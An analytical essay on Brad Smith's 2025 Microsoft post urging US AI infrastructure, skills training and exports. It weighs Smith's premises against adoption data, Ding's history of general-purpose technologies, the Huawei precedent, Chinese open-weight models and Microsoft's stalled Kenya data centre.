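# Brad Smith's "The Golden Opportunity for American AI" and the race to spread AI

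## What the January 2025 post argues

In *The golden opportunity for American AI*, a blog post published on 3 January 2025, Microsoft's vice chair and president, Brad Smith, urged the United States to build infrastructure for artificial intelligence (AI), train its population to use AI, and export American AI before other countries settle on China's. The post appeared on the first day of a new Congress, just over two weeks before Donald Trump began his second term as president.

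Smith wrote the post with the incoming Trump administration in mind and presented his plan as a continuation of an executive order on AI that Trump had approved in 2019. The post's three parts match the order's three pillars as GZERO Media described them: research investment, workforce skills and foreign markets for American technology. GZERO was reporting on a conversation with Smith at Davos later in January 2025, in a series it ran with Microsoft.

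### Smith, Microsoft and what the company sells

Smith rose to president through Microsoft's legal department. He joined in 1993, ran the law and corporate affairs group for Europe from Paris, became general counsel in 2001 and became president in 2015, according to Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US securities regulators.

Microsoft's products are easiest to describe in terms of the AI stack, the industry's name for the layers that AI needs in order to work. In *Winning the AI race*, his written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee of 8 May 2025, Smith distinguished three layers. The bottom layer is infrastructure: land, electricity, network connections, chips and the data centres that house them. It supplies compute, the processing capacity needed to train and run AI models. The platform layer above it contains the models, the data behind them and the software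 services for building on them. The top layer consists of applications, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot. Smith said the layers support one another, because customers who adopt applications enlarge the market, and a larger market pays for more infrastructure.

Microsoft earns money at every layer. Its cloud service, Azure, rents out compute and gives customers access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI as well as Microsoft's own. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported that Azure's revenue for the fiscal year exceeded $100 billion, up 41%, and that Copilot in its office software had more than 30 million paid seats.

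Microsoft therefore has a large financial stake in the policies Smith recommends, though that doesn't make his argument wrong. According to its annual report, customers outside the United States accounted for $161 billion of its $332 billion revenue in fiscal 2026, or 49%, the same share as in each of the two previous years. Only part of that revenue comes from AI, but Microsoft also warns investors in the report that it is spending on AI "in advance of fully developed revenue streams". Wider use of AI at home, open markets abroad and light regulation would all help fill data centres that Microsoft is already paying for.

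### The three parts

The part on infrastructure and research contains the number that made the headlines. Microsoft, Smith wrote, was on track to invest about $80 billion in fiscal 2025, the year to June 2025, in data centres that train AI models and run AI and cloud applications around the world. More than half would go to the United States. GeekWire thought the figure no great surprise, since the company had already reported $20 billion of capital spending for the first quarter of that fiscal year. Spending has climbed steeply since: Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue* gave capital expenditure of more than $145 billion for fiscal 2026. (That is all of Microsoft's capital spending, so the comparison with the $80 billion is a rough one.)

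Smith made a modest request for more government funding of basic research, through universities and the National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds much of American academic science. He reasoned that American research and development has two parts. Academics do most of the leading basic research, often with public money and out of curiosity, and publish the results. Companies then pay to turn some of those results into products. A few technology firms, including Microsoft, fund basic research on a large scale, but Smith did not expect them to replace public funding.

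On skills, Smith called for a "national AI talent strategy". He argued that most people need enough basic fluency to use AI at work much as they now use laptops and phones, that some need deeper technical training, and that others need a business education that prepares them to fit AI into how an organisation runs. Microsoft committed to training 2.5 million American students, workers and community members in 2025. Its programmes include an AI curriculum for community colleges and a partnership with the youth organisation 4-H to introduce 1.4 million young people to AI through an educational version of the game Minecraft.

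Smith conceded that AI will displace some jobs, but he expected the new opportunities to outweigh many of the difficulties. He believed AI could help create "the next billion AI-enabled jobs" over the coming quarter century. He also claimed that AI offers Americans without much education beyond high school their best chance this century to catch up.

The part on exports lists what Microsoft was doing abroad. In 2024 the company had announced plans to invest more than $35 billion in 14 countries within three years to build data centres for AI and cloud services. It was working with G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, to bring AI infrastructure to Kenya. It was also setting up a fund with the asset manager BlackRock and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, to provide up to $100 billion in additional funding for AI infrastructure and its supply chain.

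Adding these sums together would be misleading. The $80 billion is Microsoft's worldwide spending for a single year and may well include some of the $35 billion. The $100 billion is the upper limit for a fund that also draws on other investors. Microsoft has since made further pledges, including $50 billion for AI in the Global South, announced in February 2026. Smith called that amount "not nearly enough", according to Hersey (2026) in *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*.

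### The premises

Smith wrote a programme, and his reasons for it lie scattered through the three parts. Put in order, they run through five premises to a conclusion about policy:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology, one that raises productivity across most of an economy, as electricity did.
2. Skills decide which countries gain most from a general-purpose technology.
3. In foreign markets, the fastest first mover will probably win.
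4. China will subsidise its way into those markets, as it did in telecoms.
5. American private capital can outspend the Chinese subsidies.
6. The US government should therefore avoid heavy regulation and adopt a "pragmatic export control policy".

Premise 1 is Smith's forecast that AI is "poised to become" a general-purpose technology. He explained the idea at more length in a podcast interview of July 2025, CSIS's *The Golden Opportunity for American AI featuring Brad Smith* (2025). (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a Washington think tank on whose board Smith sits.) A lawnmower only cuts grass, whereas electricity runs factories, offices, heating and lighting. His examples for AI were two medical assistants, one that listens to a consultation and writes the notes, and another that drafts a reading of a chest X-ray for the radiologist to check. Electricity and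 the telephone took half a century or more to reach 80% of Americans, because someone had to build a physical grid first. AI can travel over existing networks, so Smith guessed it would take 20 years or less.

Smith has stated premise 2 in a weaker and a stronger form, and only the stronger one supports the claim that skills *decide* who gains. In January he called worker training "one of the most important elements" in spreading a general-purpose technology across an economy, and cited apprenticeships, land-grant colleges and computer science departments from past industrial revolutions. He gave the stronger form in his May testimony to the Senate. He said that the countries that benefit most from a technology are those that adopt it most quickly and broadly, not necessarily those that invented it, and that in each industrial revolution the winner was the nation that trained its people fastest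 and most widely.

Smith based premise 3 on "potential network effects". A product has network effects when each new user makes it more valuable to the others. Microsoft tells investors in its annual report that a well-established platform benefits its users, the developers who write applications for it and its owner, and that users who leave may have to pay to move their data and buy new applications. Economists call it lock-in when switching costs so much that customers stay with their first supplier. Smith applied the idea to whole countries. He wrote that a country that standardises on China's AI platform will likely keep relying on it. He hedged both steps with "likely" and called the network effects only "potential".

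Smith supported premise 4 with the precedent of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, whose subsidised products became the backbone of many countries' networks. He cited only "early signs" that China was doing the same with AI. He wrote that it was starting to offer developing countries subsidised access to scarce chips and was promising to build data centres for them. He expected the subsidies to go above all to Africa, Asia and Latin America.

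Smith argues that the AI contest differs from the telecoms one because American technology companies and the international funds they work with now invest on a scale that China will find difficult to match (premise 5), whereas the United States and Europe had nothing comparable to counter Chinese telecoms subsidies. He concludes that Washington does not need to respond with subsidies of its own, although development banks and foreign aid "may have a role to play" in parts of the developing world. Six months later, in the CSIS interview, he gave public money somewhat more weight, saying that American AI would probably need development finance from the US government and institutions like the World Bank to reach Africa before Chinese AI did.

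Smith claimed that the American advantage went beyond money. He wrote that American companies had better technology, from chips to models to applications, and that customers trust American products more. By July he was slightly more cautious about the technology, calling it "as good or better" than China's in every area, and he called trust the most important advantage. His argument depends on at least one of these two claims, because outspending a rival is of limited use if customers prefer the rival's product.

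The conclusion, number 6, has two halves. Smith gave regulation a single sentence, saying that the country cannot afford to slow its private sector with "heavy-handed regulations". He did not say which regulations he meant. He has since asked for more rules and clearer ones. In July 2026 he described his position as "don't be heavy-handed, but have enough of a touch" (Nolan 2026, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*). By October he was calling for global safety regulation that would include an emergency brake for AI developers (Revell 2026, *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*).

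The other half concerns export controls, the legal limits on which goods and technologies a company may send abroad, and to whom. Smith wrote that the government was right to protect sensitive AI components, but he called the race to spread American technology "even more important". In his view, a pragmatic policy would require strong security in the data centres that hold the components, while letting American companies expand rapidly and giving friendly countries a reliable supply. The January post gives no further detail, but in the CSIS interview Smith cited as a model the treaties under which more than 50 countries use American nuclear power technology, on terms designed to stop them from building bombs with it or passing material on.

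### Three meanings of "diffusion"

In the January post, Smith wrote of the "spread" and "adoption" of AI and did not use the word "diffusion". The word is common in the later debate, including Smith's own contributions, and has three meanings there that are easy to confuse.

One sense of diffusion is domestic adoption, meaning how widely a country's own people, firms and government use AI. Smith meant this when he told the Senate in May 2025 that the nation must win "the AI diffusion race". Under that heading he discussed AI in schools, community college training and government agencies' use of AI. Premises 1 and 2 are about diffusion in this sense.

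"Diffusion" can also mean the spread of a nation's AI abroad. In that sense, the diffusion race is the competition between the United States and China to have other countries use their AI, which is the subject of premises 3 to 5. Smith's testimony treated exports as a separate priority from the "diffusion race", but elsewhere in the same document he used both meanings, urging the country to drive diffusion "both domestically and as a leading American export". Either kind of diffusion can happen without the other. For example, Americans might use AI in every office while most of the world buys it from China.

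The narrowest meaning is the spread of advanced chips. This does not always spread American AI, since a foreign data centre full of American chips can run a Chinese model. The meaning comes from the AI Diffusion Rule, a US export regulation that sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could receive. The Biden administration announced the rule on 13 January 2025, ten days after Smith's post, which does not mention it. Smith attacked the rule by name in a separate Microsoft post on 27 February, *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*.

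## Adoption, skills and regulation at home

Most of the gains from a general-purpose technology come from its use by thousands of firms that had no part in inventing it, so a country can benefit greatly from a technology developed elsewhere. Smith told the Senate that leadership in advancing such a technology gives a country "a major edge", but that using it quickly and broadly matters more.

### The historical cases

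Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, made the scholarly case for this view in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding argues that a country pulls ahead when it spreads a general-purpose technology through its economy faster than its rivals do, a process that takes decades. He attributes this faster spread to "skill infrastructure", meaning the schools, colleges and associations that train large numbers of ordinary engineers to apply the technology. He rejects the leading-sector model, in which a country gets ahead by monopolising innovation in a new, fast-growing industry.

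In *Jeffrey Ding*, an undated episode of his podcast Tools and Weapons, Smith called Ding's book the most important book about technology published in 2024 and said that Microsoft had bought 600 copies. The book plausibly influenced Smith's January post, which relies on the same three industrial revolutions, but the influence is undocumented. The post does not name Ding, and Smith did not tell him on the podcast that it drew on the book.

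Cotton textiles were the fast-growing industry in Britain between about 1760 and 1840. Ding gives more credit to iron machinery, which improved gradually but allowed one industry after another to mechanise. Smith attributes the spread of ironworking to apprenticeships and technical associations, which taught workers the new skills. This case is weak evidence that use matters more than invention, because Britain was strong in both. Smith also credits the steam engine with starting the industrial revolution there.

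The American case is stronger. Between 1870 and 1914 the United States became the leading economic power, although Germany had the more celebrated breakthroughs in chemicals. Ding credits machine tools, which shape metal and wood precisely enough to make parts interchangeable. The owner of a broken bicycle could replace one part instead of having the whole machine rebuilt, and the same method worked across manufacturing. This method required mechanical engineers, many of whom trained at the land-grant colleges set up under the federal Morrill Act. Britain trained too few engineers, while Germany trained enough but gave them very little practical work in the laboratory and workshop, according to Ding's comparison of curricula.

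From the 1960s to 2000 the rival was Japan, whose firms led in consumer electronics, but American companies used computers across more of the economy. Ding, like Smith, credits computer science departments. American universities experimented with many kinds of computer science teaching, while Japan built up a few centres of excellence from the top down. Ding adds that the United States attracted software engineers from around the world, which Smith's post doesn't mention.

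Other scholars have challenged both the history and its use as a guide to policy. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects four reviews of Ding's book and his reply. David Kang thinks Japan failed to catch up for simpler reasons, namely a much smaller population and a political culture that resisted reform. Ding replied that Japan came close: in the early 1990s its output per person peaked at around 85% of the American level, and its total output reached 71%.

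Daniel Drezner's objection matters more for Smith. Drezner considers the theory useful only in retrospect, because nobody can reliably tell in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen add that Ding doesn't specify which institutions work, and Ding concedes this. The institutions have ranged from evening lectures at mechanics' institutes to computer science degrees, and all they have in common is that they spread engineering knowledge widely. The history therefore gives a government good reason to care about skills, but little help in choosing which courses to fund.

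It also gives more support to Smith's proposals for training engineers than to those for teaching everyone basic AI fluency. The "average" engineers in Ding's theory are people who can, for example, fit a language model into an insurance company's systems. Smith wants to train such people too, and both men favour community colleges. But Ding's cases don't address basic fluency for everyone, which is the aim of much of Smith's plan.

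### How many Americans use AI

Microsoft publishes estimates of how many people use AI in each country. Its measure is the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot, during the period in question. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain the method. They start from telemetry, the usage data that Windows computers send to Microsoft, and look for visits to sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. They leave out people with less than 90 minutes of use in a month, who would pull the figures down. Then they multiply three numbers:

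*share using AI = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer × adjustment for phones*

The adjustment for phones is the least reliable part of the estimate. Misra and colleagues assume that people divide their AI use between phones and computers the same way they divide their other internet use. To avoid counting people twice, they also subtract an estimate of how many use AI on both. If 20% of a population used AI on a computer and 15% on a phone, they would take the overlap to be 20% of 15%, or 3%, for a total of 32%. The true overlap is probably larger, so the totals may be slightly too high.

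In countries where few users agree to share their data, including parts of Europe, the researchers blend the local figure with the global average. Most of Europe's leading countries are well above that average, so the blending probably lowers their scores. It can't explain why so many of them rank above the United States.

The larger limitation is that the measure counts people regardless of how they use AI. A programmer who directs AI agents all day counts the same as someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe. It also doesn't capture productivity, which the argument about general-purpose technologies depends on.

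The figures below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), except those for South Korea in 2026 and those in the last row, which come from a Chinese news summary of Microsoft's findings, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

| Period | United States | US rank | South Korea | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 26.3% | 23rd | 25.9% | 15.1% |
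| Second half of 2025 | 28.3% | 24th | 30.7% | 16.3% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 31.3% | 21st | 37.1% | 17.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 33.0% | 21st | 40.6% | 18.8% |

The American share has risen in every period, and faster than the world's. The US rank has changed little because the countries ranked near it have also advanced. The leaders are far ahead, with the United Arab Emirates above 70% and Singapore at 64.3%.

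These numbers raise doubts about a strategy led by infrastructure. The United States leads the world in AI infrastructure and in the most advanced models, but Microsoft concluded from the country's low rank in adoption that such leadership does not by itself produce broad use. Richer countries generally use more AI, yet Misra and colleagues found that the United States uses less than its income would predict.

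Microsoft attributes South Korea's rapid rise in AI adoption to government policy, a great improvement in the Korean of OpenAI's models, and a craze for cartoon-style pictures made with ChatGPT. This supports Smith's claim that a country can gain users without inventing the technology, since the models were American. It gives less support to his claim that skills decide the outcome, because better Korean and the picture craze brought in people who had taken no course. In the Emirates, Microsoft emphasises an early national strategy and public trust. About 67% of people there trust AI, compared with 32% of Americans.

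Differences within the United States also suggest that more data centres would not be enough. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* reports average usage of 32.9% in metropolitan counties and 16.2% in rural ones. People in both can use the same chatbots, so the gap probably comes from differences in jobs, education, age, internet connections or attitudes. Usage was also higher in counties with a larger share of residents aged 18 to 24 (28.6%, against 20.3% elsewhere). Microsoft sees this as a sign of colleges' influence, which would fit Smith's emphasis on education, but young people may use more AI wherever they live.

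Infrastructure could still matter a lot for how heavily people use AI, since someone who runs AI agents all day needs far more compute than someone who asks an occasional question. The ranking is also a poor guide to the contest Smith cares about most, between the United States and China. Several of the top countries are small, and Microsoft has too little data from China to determine whether Americans or Chinese use AI more widely.

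Smith guesses that AI will reach 80% of Americans in 20 years or less, though he doubts that anything could do so in under ten, because people change their habits slowly. To support his guess, he gave CSIS two examples of technologies that needed no new grid. Radio was wireless and took only 15 to 20 years, and the internet could use telephone and television cables that were already in the ground. AI does need new data centres, which Smith compared to power plants plugged into an existing grid.

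The figures so far are compatible with his guess. The US share rose by almost 7 percentage points between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. As a rough extrapolation, at about 7 points a year it would reach 80% around 2033, some eleven years after ChatGPT appeared. But adoption tends to slow once the keenest users have joined, and Smith meant heavy everyday use, a stricter standard than the one in Microsoft's reports.

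### Training and jobs

Microsoft's most specific promise on skills was to train 2.5 million Americans in 2025. Smith wrote on Microsoft's blog in January that the company was "on a path" to do this, and he used the same words in his Senate testimony in May. Both statements are forecasts, so they don't show whether Microsoft reached the number.

They also leave the effect of the training unclear. In January Smith described skills that would help people find new jobs, change careers and start businesses. In May he described "basic AI skills". A short online introduction and a full college course might both count, and Smith's post included no measure, such as later employment or wages, to distinguish them. The target is also modest, at a little over 1% of working-age Americans. Even if every trainee had been new to AI and had kept using it, the US share in Microsoft's figures would have risen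 by only about one percentage point.

Smith's optimism about jobs is harder to check. He models his "next billion AI-enabled jobs" on the billion or more knowledge workers of the personal computer and smartphone era. But an accountant who starts using AI might well count as having an AI-enabled job, even though no new job has been created. The world could therefore gain a billion AI-enabled jobs while total employment stayed flat or fell.

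Microsoft's most relevant evidence is about software developers, whose work AI has changed early and deeply. According to Microsoft, the United States had about 2.2 million developers in 2025, a record and 8.5% more than the year before. In March 2026 the number was about 4% higher than a year earlier. Microsoft suggests that when software becomes cheaper, organisations commission more of it, so demand for developers can grow even as each one produces more.

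This is evidence against the fear that AI coding tools would immediately shrink the profession, but it doesn't show much more. Total employment can rise while openings for beginners disappear, and developers may be unusual because the AI boom itself creates work for them. Output is also growing much faster than employment, with uploads of code changes up 78% worldwide in a year. If demand for software stopped growing so quickly, the same productivity gains could reduce the number of jobs. Microsoft itself says it is too early to know the full effect.

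Wei and Solingen raised a related doubt in their review of Ding, asking whether AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies because it replaces workers faster. AI systems can increasingly write the software that puts AI to use, whereas machine tools could not train mechanical engineers or redesign a factory. To the extent that AI takes over this work, a country will need fewer people with the skills that decided earlier industrial revolutions, which weakens the historical argument for mass training. Companies would still need people who understand their business well enough to know what to ask for and to judge the result.

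### Regulation and the race

Smith also claims that the United States "cannot afford" to slow its private sector with heavy-handed regulations. The reasoning is that if American companies slow down, Chinese companies will take markets the Americans might have won.

Critics regard such arguments as lobbying because the companies that invoke the race would bear the cost of the rules. The argument also works equally well against any rule, however cheap or useful, as long as China keeps competing. Smith's post is open to this criticism. It does not name the regulations, estimate how much they would slow anyone down, or compare them with the rules that Chinese companies face, so readers cannot check whether he is right.

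Safety rules also seem unlikely to reduce the American lead by much. Testing models and reporting accidents mostly take staff time, which is cheap compared with data centres. If a new rule cost Microsoft $100 million a year, that would be less than 0.1% of its capital spending in fiscal 2026. Delay could be a more serious problem, but if the winner is the country that uses AI most broadly over the next two decades, as Smith argues, a few months of testing before a model's release should not matter much.

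Some rules might speed up adoption. Smith told CSIS that technologies catch on when people find them useful and trust them, and Americans' trust in AI is low. European countries, where regulation is generally stricter, held 18 of the top 30 places in the ranking by Misra and colleagues. This is weak evidence that regulation helps, since the European Union is still phasing in its AI law and these countries differ from the United States in many other ways.

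The best reply is that regulation covers very different things, and some of it affects adoption directly. Rules about how hospitals, banks and employers may use AI can hold back thousands of organisations at once. Delays add up if every new model needs approval. Vague rules can be worse than strict ones, because companies avoid uses that are in fact legal. Smith complained in July 2026 that American rules were unclear. Delay also looks more dangerous to anyone who thinks having the most capable models matters more than adoption.

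This reply is a good argument against some rules but not others. Making every hospital or bank obtain a licence before using AI could seriously slow the adoption Smith wants, but requiring a handful of the largest developers to test their models and report accidents probably would not.

In October 2026 Smith called for binding rules on AI companies. He told the BBC that AI was moving "faster than the speed of safety" and that voluntary pledges were no longer enough (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*). He wanted any AI system that controls autonomous devices or critical infrastructure to have an emergency brake, both at the company running the model and in the cloud service underneath. He also wanted a legal duty to tell victims when an AI agent breaks into their systems, similar to existing duties after a data breach.

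He suggested that government evaluators might have to approve the most advanced models before release, much as inspectors certify passenger aircraft. He called this the most important of the three measures but was tentative about the details, saying that governments should build on their experience with other products and "think about how to apply it to AI". He thought Britain should lead because its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has the best technical capability in the world.

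This qualifies the 2025 position more than it reverses it. Smith had objected only to "heavy-handed" rules, and in Tools and Weapons' *Governing AI* he had presented a five-point blueprint for AI policy, law and regulation, which Microsoft published in May 2023. Emergency brakes and incident reports need not slow a company much, but required approval before release holds a model back until the evaluators are satisfied. Anyone who favours it must believe that the country can accept some delay, and Smith's position has changed on this point. If only Britain and the United States adopted such rules, the United States would lose some ground in the race. Global rules would ease this conflict with his argument about the race, because they would delay Chinese developers too.

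The October proposals also make it harder to dismiss Smith's views as lobbying against regulation, because a company that simply wanted to avoid rules would not invite the government to approve its models. But a large company might prefer rules that it can afford to follow more easily than smaller competitors can.

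## Whether the first mover wins abroad

Smith infers in the January post that, because of network effects, the fastest first mover will probably win the race to spread AI. His case for hurrying abroad depends on this inference. If it is wrong, the United States has time to export AI more slowly and carefully than he recommends.

### From network effects to a race

A telephone network has a direct network effect, since each new subscriber is one more person for the others to call. AI products mostly lack this effect. A chatbot becomes no more useful to a teacher in Kenya when a teacher in Peru starts using it. But a popular model helps later customers indirectly, because it attracts developers who build tools for it and engineers who learn to adapt it.

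Lock-in concerns a single customer's cost of leaving. Roughly, it pays to switch suppliers when

*yearly gain from switching × years of use > one-off cost of switching*

A ministry that could save $200,000 a year for five years should therefore accept a switching cost of up to $1 million. Because AI improves quickly, a customer who doesn't switch may end up with a much worse product, so the yearly gain from switching can be large.

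Smith's post doesn't distinguish lock-in from network effects, but they have different consequences. If lock-in is strong and network effects between countries are weak, Kenya's choice of an American supplier gives Peru little reason to follow, and each power could keep the countries it reached first. Speed would still matter in each country, but nobody would win the race as a whole. One power could win overall only if network effects between countries outweighed differences in price, language and politics. Smith's post gives no evidence of effects that strong.

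### How hard each layer is to change

Models are the easiest layer to change, at least for customers who use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. To switch, the customer has to test the new model, repeat any extra training on its own data and rewrite instructions that suited the old one. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, the law professor Sharma (2026) considers dependence on such a model shallow for now, because a ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter has not yet committed to a supplier.

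Developers do switch. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026, with about 61% of usage among the top models, according to Lawfare. This is a success for China, but it also shows how quickly developers will abandon whoever came first. (They are an unusually mobile group, since easy switching is the point of OpenRouter. Governments probably move more slowly.)

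Cloud services are harder to leave, because customers have to move data, rebuild security settings and retrain staff. Switching chips can also be hard, since the owner of a data centre has already paid for them and many engineers depend on CUDA, the software for programming Nvidia's chips. But Sharma estimates that moving a Chinese model onto American chips takes days, and a customer who rents compute may not care which chips supply it. Applications vary in how hard they are to replace. A bank can change the model behind its help desk without customers noticing, whereas a new office suite disrupts everyone who works with it.

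Suppliers can deepen lock-in by tying the layers together. In August 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in a data format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. Eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's spring 2026 model running on the day of its release. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models partly to attract customers to its cloud. American companies also bundle products. Microsoft, for example, sells Copilot inside its office software.

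A health ministry could download Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026 by the Chinese company Moonshot, and run it on an American cloud. The ministry would pay the cloud company, which buys American chips, and the US government could cut off the service. Moonshot might also earn something, because its licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. The Chinese government could not take back the downloaded model, but it could withhold later versions, and Sharma reports that it is considering export controls on the most advanced ones. China would also gain some influence over how the model answers questions on subjects such as Taiwan, unless the ministry retrained it.

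This ministry would count as a win for China in a ranking by model and as a win for the United States in a ranking by cloud spending. The American position looks stronger when measured by revenue or by the difficulty of switching, since the ministry could replace Kimi much faster than its cloud. The Trump administration has reportedly considered making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. If it did, the ministry might keep the model and move to a Chinese cloud, and the United States would lose the more durable part of the relationship. Microsoft, which would lose such customers, joined Nvidia, Meta and more than 230 other organisations in warning against broad restrictions on open models.

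### The telecoms precedent

Smith's main historical example undermines his claim about first movers. Lucent, Alcatel, Ericsson and Nokia built the early telecoms equipment and defined the international standards. Huawei came later, invested in innovation, sold at subsidised prices and overtook them across much of the developing world. The example is, however, good evidence that subsidies can win markets.

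Smith could reply that being first in each country is what matters. In 2006 ZTE, a state-controlled Chinese manufacturer, offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in credit to build a national network, on terms that Sharma says no Western lender would match. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. On this reading of the precedent, the first company to make an affordable offer wins, whoever invented the technology, and cheap finance matters at least as much as speed.

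Telecoms operators did get locked in to their suppliers, and switching was expensive. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American networks. The approved costs then rose to $4.98 billion, and the work remains unfinished after six years. Despite American pressure, Huawei had 34% of the world market for telecoms equipment in 2024, two percentage points more than in 2018, according to the technology think tank ITIF (2025). KrASIA's *Huawei and ZTE take AI to Belt and Road* cites a figure of 31%, more than double the share of Ericsson or Nokia.

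Yet that is only a third of the market, and it includes Huawei's sales in China. Ethiopia also regained some bargaining power by splitting its next contract between ZTE and Huawei, although both are Chinese.

The analogy between telecoms and AI works best for data centres, where some of the same Chinese companies are offering equipment and training. Huawei has promised to train 300,000 Pakistanis and 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa, though it is uncertain whether China will have enough chips to fill the data centres. The analogy works badly for models, because replacing a file is much easier than replacing a country's radio masts. The United States also starts from a better position than it had in telecoms, where its own manufacturers collapsed. American cloud companies are strong, and many African governments' AI projects already rely on them.

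### Chinese models abroad

From its own usage data, Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's market share in late 2025 at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. American services face restrictions in these countries, so the shares are weak evidence of what people choose when both are available.

Africa is a better test. Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek's use there was two to four times the level in other regions. Criddle (2026) reported in the Financial Times article *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* that DeepSeek's market share was 18% in Ethiopia and 17% in Zimbabwe. Those are large shares for a newcomer, but other suppliers still hold more than four-fifths of each market.

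Microsoft attributes DeepSeek's spread to a free chatbot that needs no credit card, open weights, and promotion in Africa with partners such as Huawei, including through telecoms services. None of these is a network effect, so a person who chose DeepSeek because it was free could leave as soon as someone offered a better free product. Uptake was minimal in Israel and South Korea, where people already had alternatives that met their needs.

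The African estimates are also uncertain. Bright Simons of IMANI, a Ghanaian think tank, told Criddle that there was no "scientifically rigorous way" to establish whether DeepSeek was pulling ahead in Africa, but he agreed that cost pushes Africans towards open models, whether Chinese ones or Meta's Llama. Microsoft's method could understate the Chinese share, since it probably misses people who use a downloaded model inside another company's app.

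Smith's tone has changed with the evidence. In January 2025 he wrote that American companies had better technology at every level. A year later he told Criddle that China now had more than one competitive open model and that subsidies let Chinese companies undercut American prices. In February 2026 he called subsidies "the core strategy" China had used to disrupt telecoms, and pointed out that Huawei and Alibaba already had data centres around the world (Invezz, 2026).

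The competition has since become tougher. According to Sharma, Kimi K3 was within one generation of the leading American models on independent measures. Moonshot's revenue from paid access has reportedly tripled since the model's release. At a United Nations conference in Geneva in July 2026, Chinese officials and executives pitched free models to ministers from countries including Pakistan and Zambia. Capelouto (2026) reported in *Token diplomacy* that the heads of the leading American AI companies stayed away, though Microsoft, Google and Meta were well represented. Capelouto also cites the analyst Kyle Chan, who thinks China's AI diplomacy has little substance so far.

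### Whether private capital is enough

In January 2025 Smith expected American private investment to outweigh Chinese subsidies. He has a good case on total spending. Microsoft's capital spending of more than $145 billion in fiscal 2026 was over eight times the roughly $17 billion a year that Sharma gives for Alibaba's new infrastructure. But private investors invest where they expect a return, and the poorest countries often cannot offer one.

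Smith made much the same point to CSIS in July 2025, when he called for development finance. He said markets brought electricity to America's cities, but many farms had to wait for government involvement and new kinds of finance in the 1930s. About 43% of Africans still have no electricity. In January 2026 he told Criddle more bluntly that private capital alone would not be enough to compete with subsidised Chinese companies, especially in regions like Africa. He wanted development banks or other lenders to help build data centres and subsidise electricity.

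Heise's *Microsoft warns of China's dominance in emerging markets* nevertheless reported that Smith did not want public funds for American AI companies. The two positions are compatible if the money goes to African borrowers and power grids, although some of it would then pay for American cloud services. Either way, Smith has largely given up the claim that private capital is enough in the places where he most fears Chinese subsidies.

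In Kenya, for example, Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion data centre in May 2024, to run on geothermal power and open two years later. At last report, the developers had not broken ground. Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya's $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) reports that President William Ruto blamed the delay on a shortage of electricity. The project would have needed a third of the country's capacity of about 3,000 megawatts. Kenya's Treasury had also not approved funding.

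Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026) gave a further reason. Microsoft and G42 wanted the government to promise to pay each year for a set amount of computing capacity, and talks broke down when the government could not guarantee as much as Microsoft wanted. PC Gamer reported that a Kenyan official, John Tanui, had told an interviewer that the plans had "not failed or withdrawn". But in September, *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) still called the project Microsoft's most stalled in Africa.

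The obstacle was that Microsoft wanted someone else to carry the risk of too few customers, not that it lacked capital. That is reasonable for a business, but a state lender can absorb this risk. Smaller projects may fare better. A subsidiary of Airtel Africa began building a 44-megawatt data centre in Kenya in September 2025, and Microsoft pledged $329 million in April 2026 to expand its cloud services in South Africa, where it already has data centres. Microsoft has also pledged $50 billion for the Global South, but that total covers many countries and does not show how much will reach those that cannot guarantee demand.

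The US government has its own export programme, which President Trump ordered in July 2025 to support groups of companies that offer a full AI stack. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) counted 78 applications by July 2026. *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that this was three times the internal estimate and that officials worried they had too few staff to do the work.

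In November the Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. American diplomats will offer the groups' packages to foreign buyers, and the groups get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. After 16 months the programme had produced a list of approved sellers. A referral is also much less than the guaranteed payments Microsoft wanted in Kenya.

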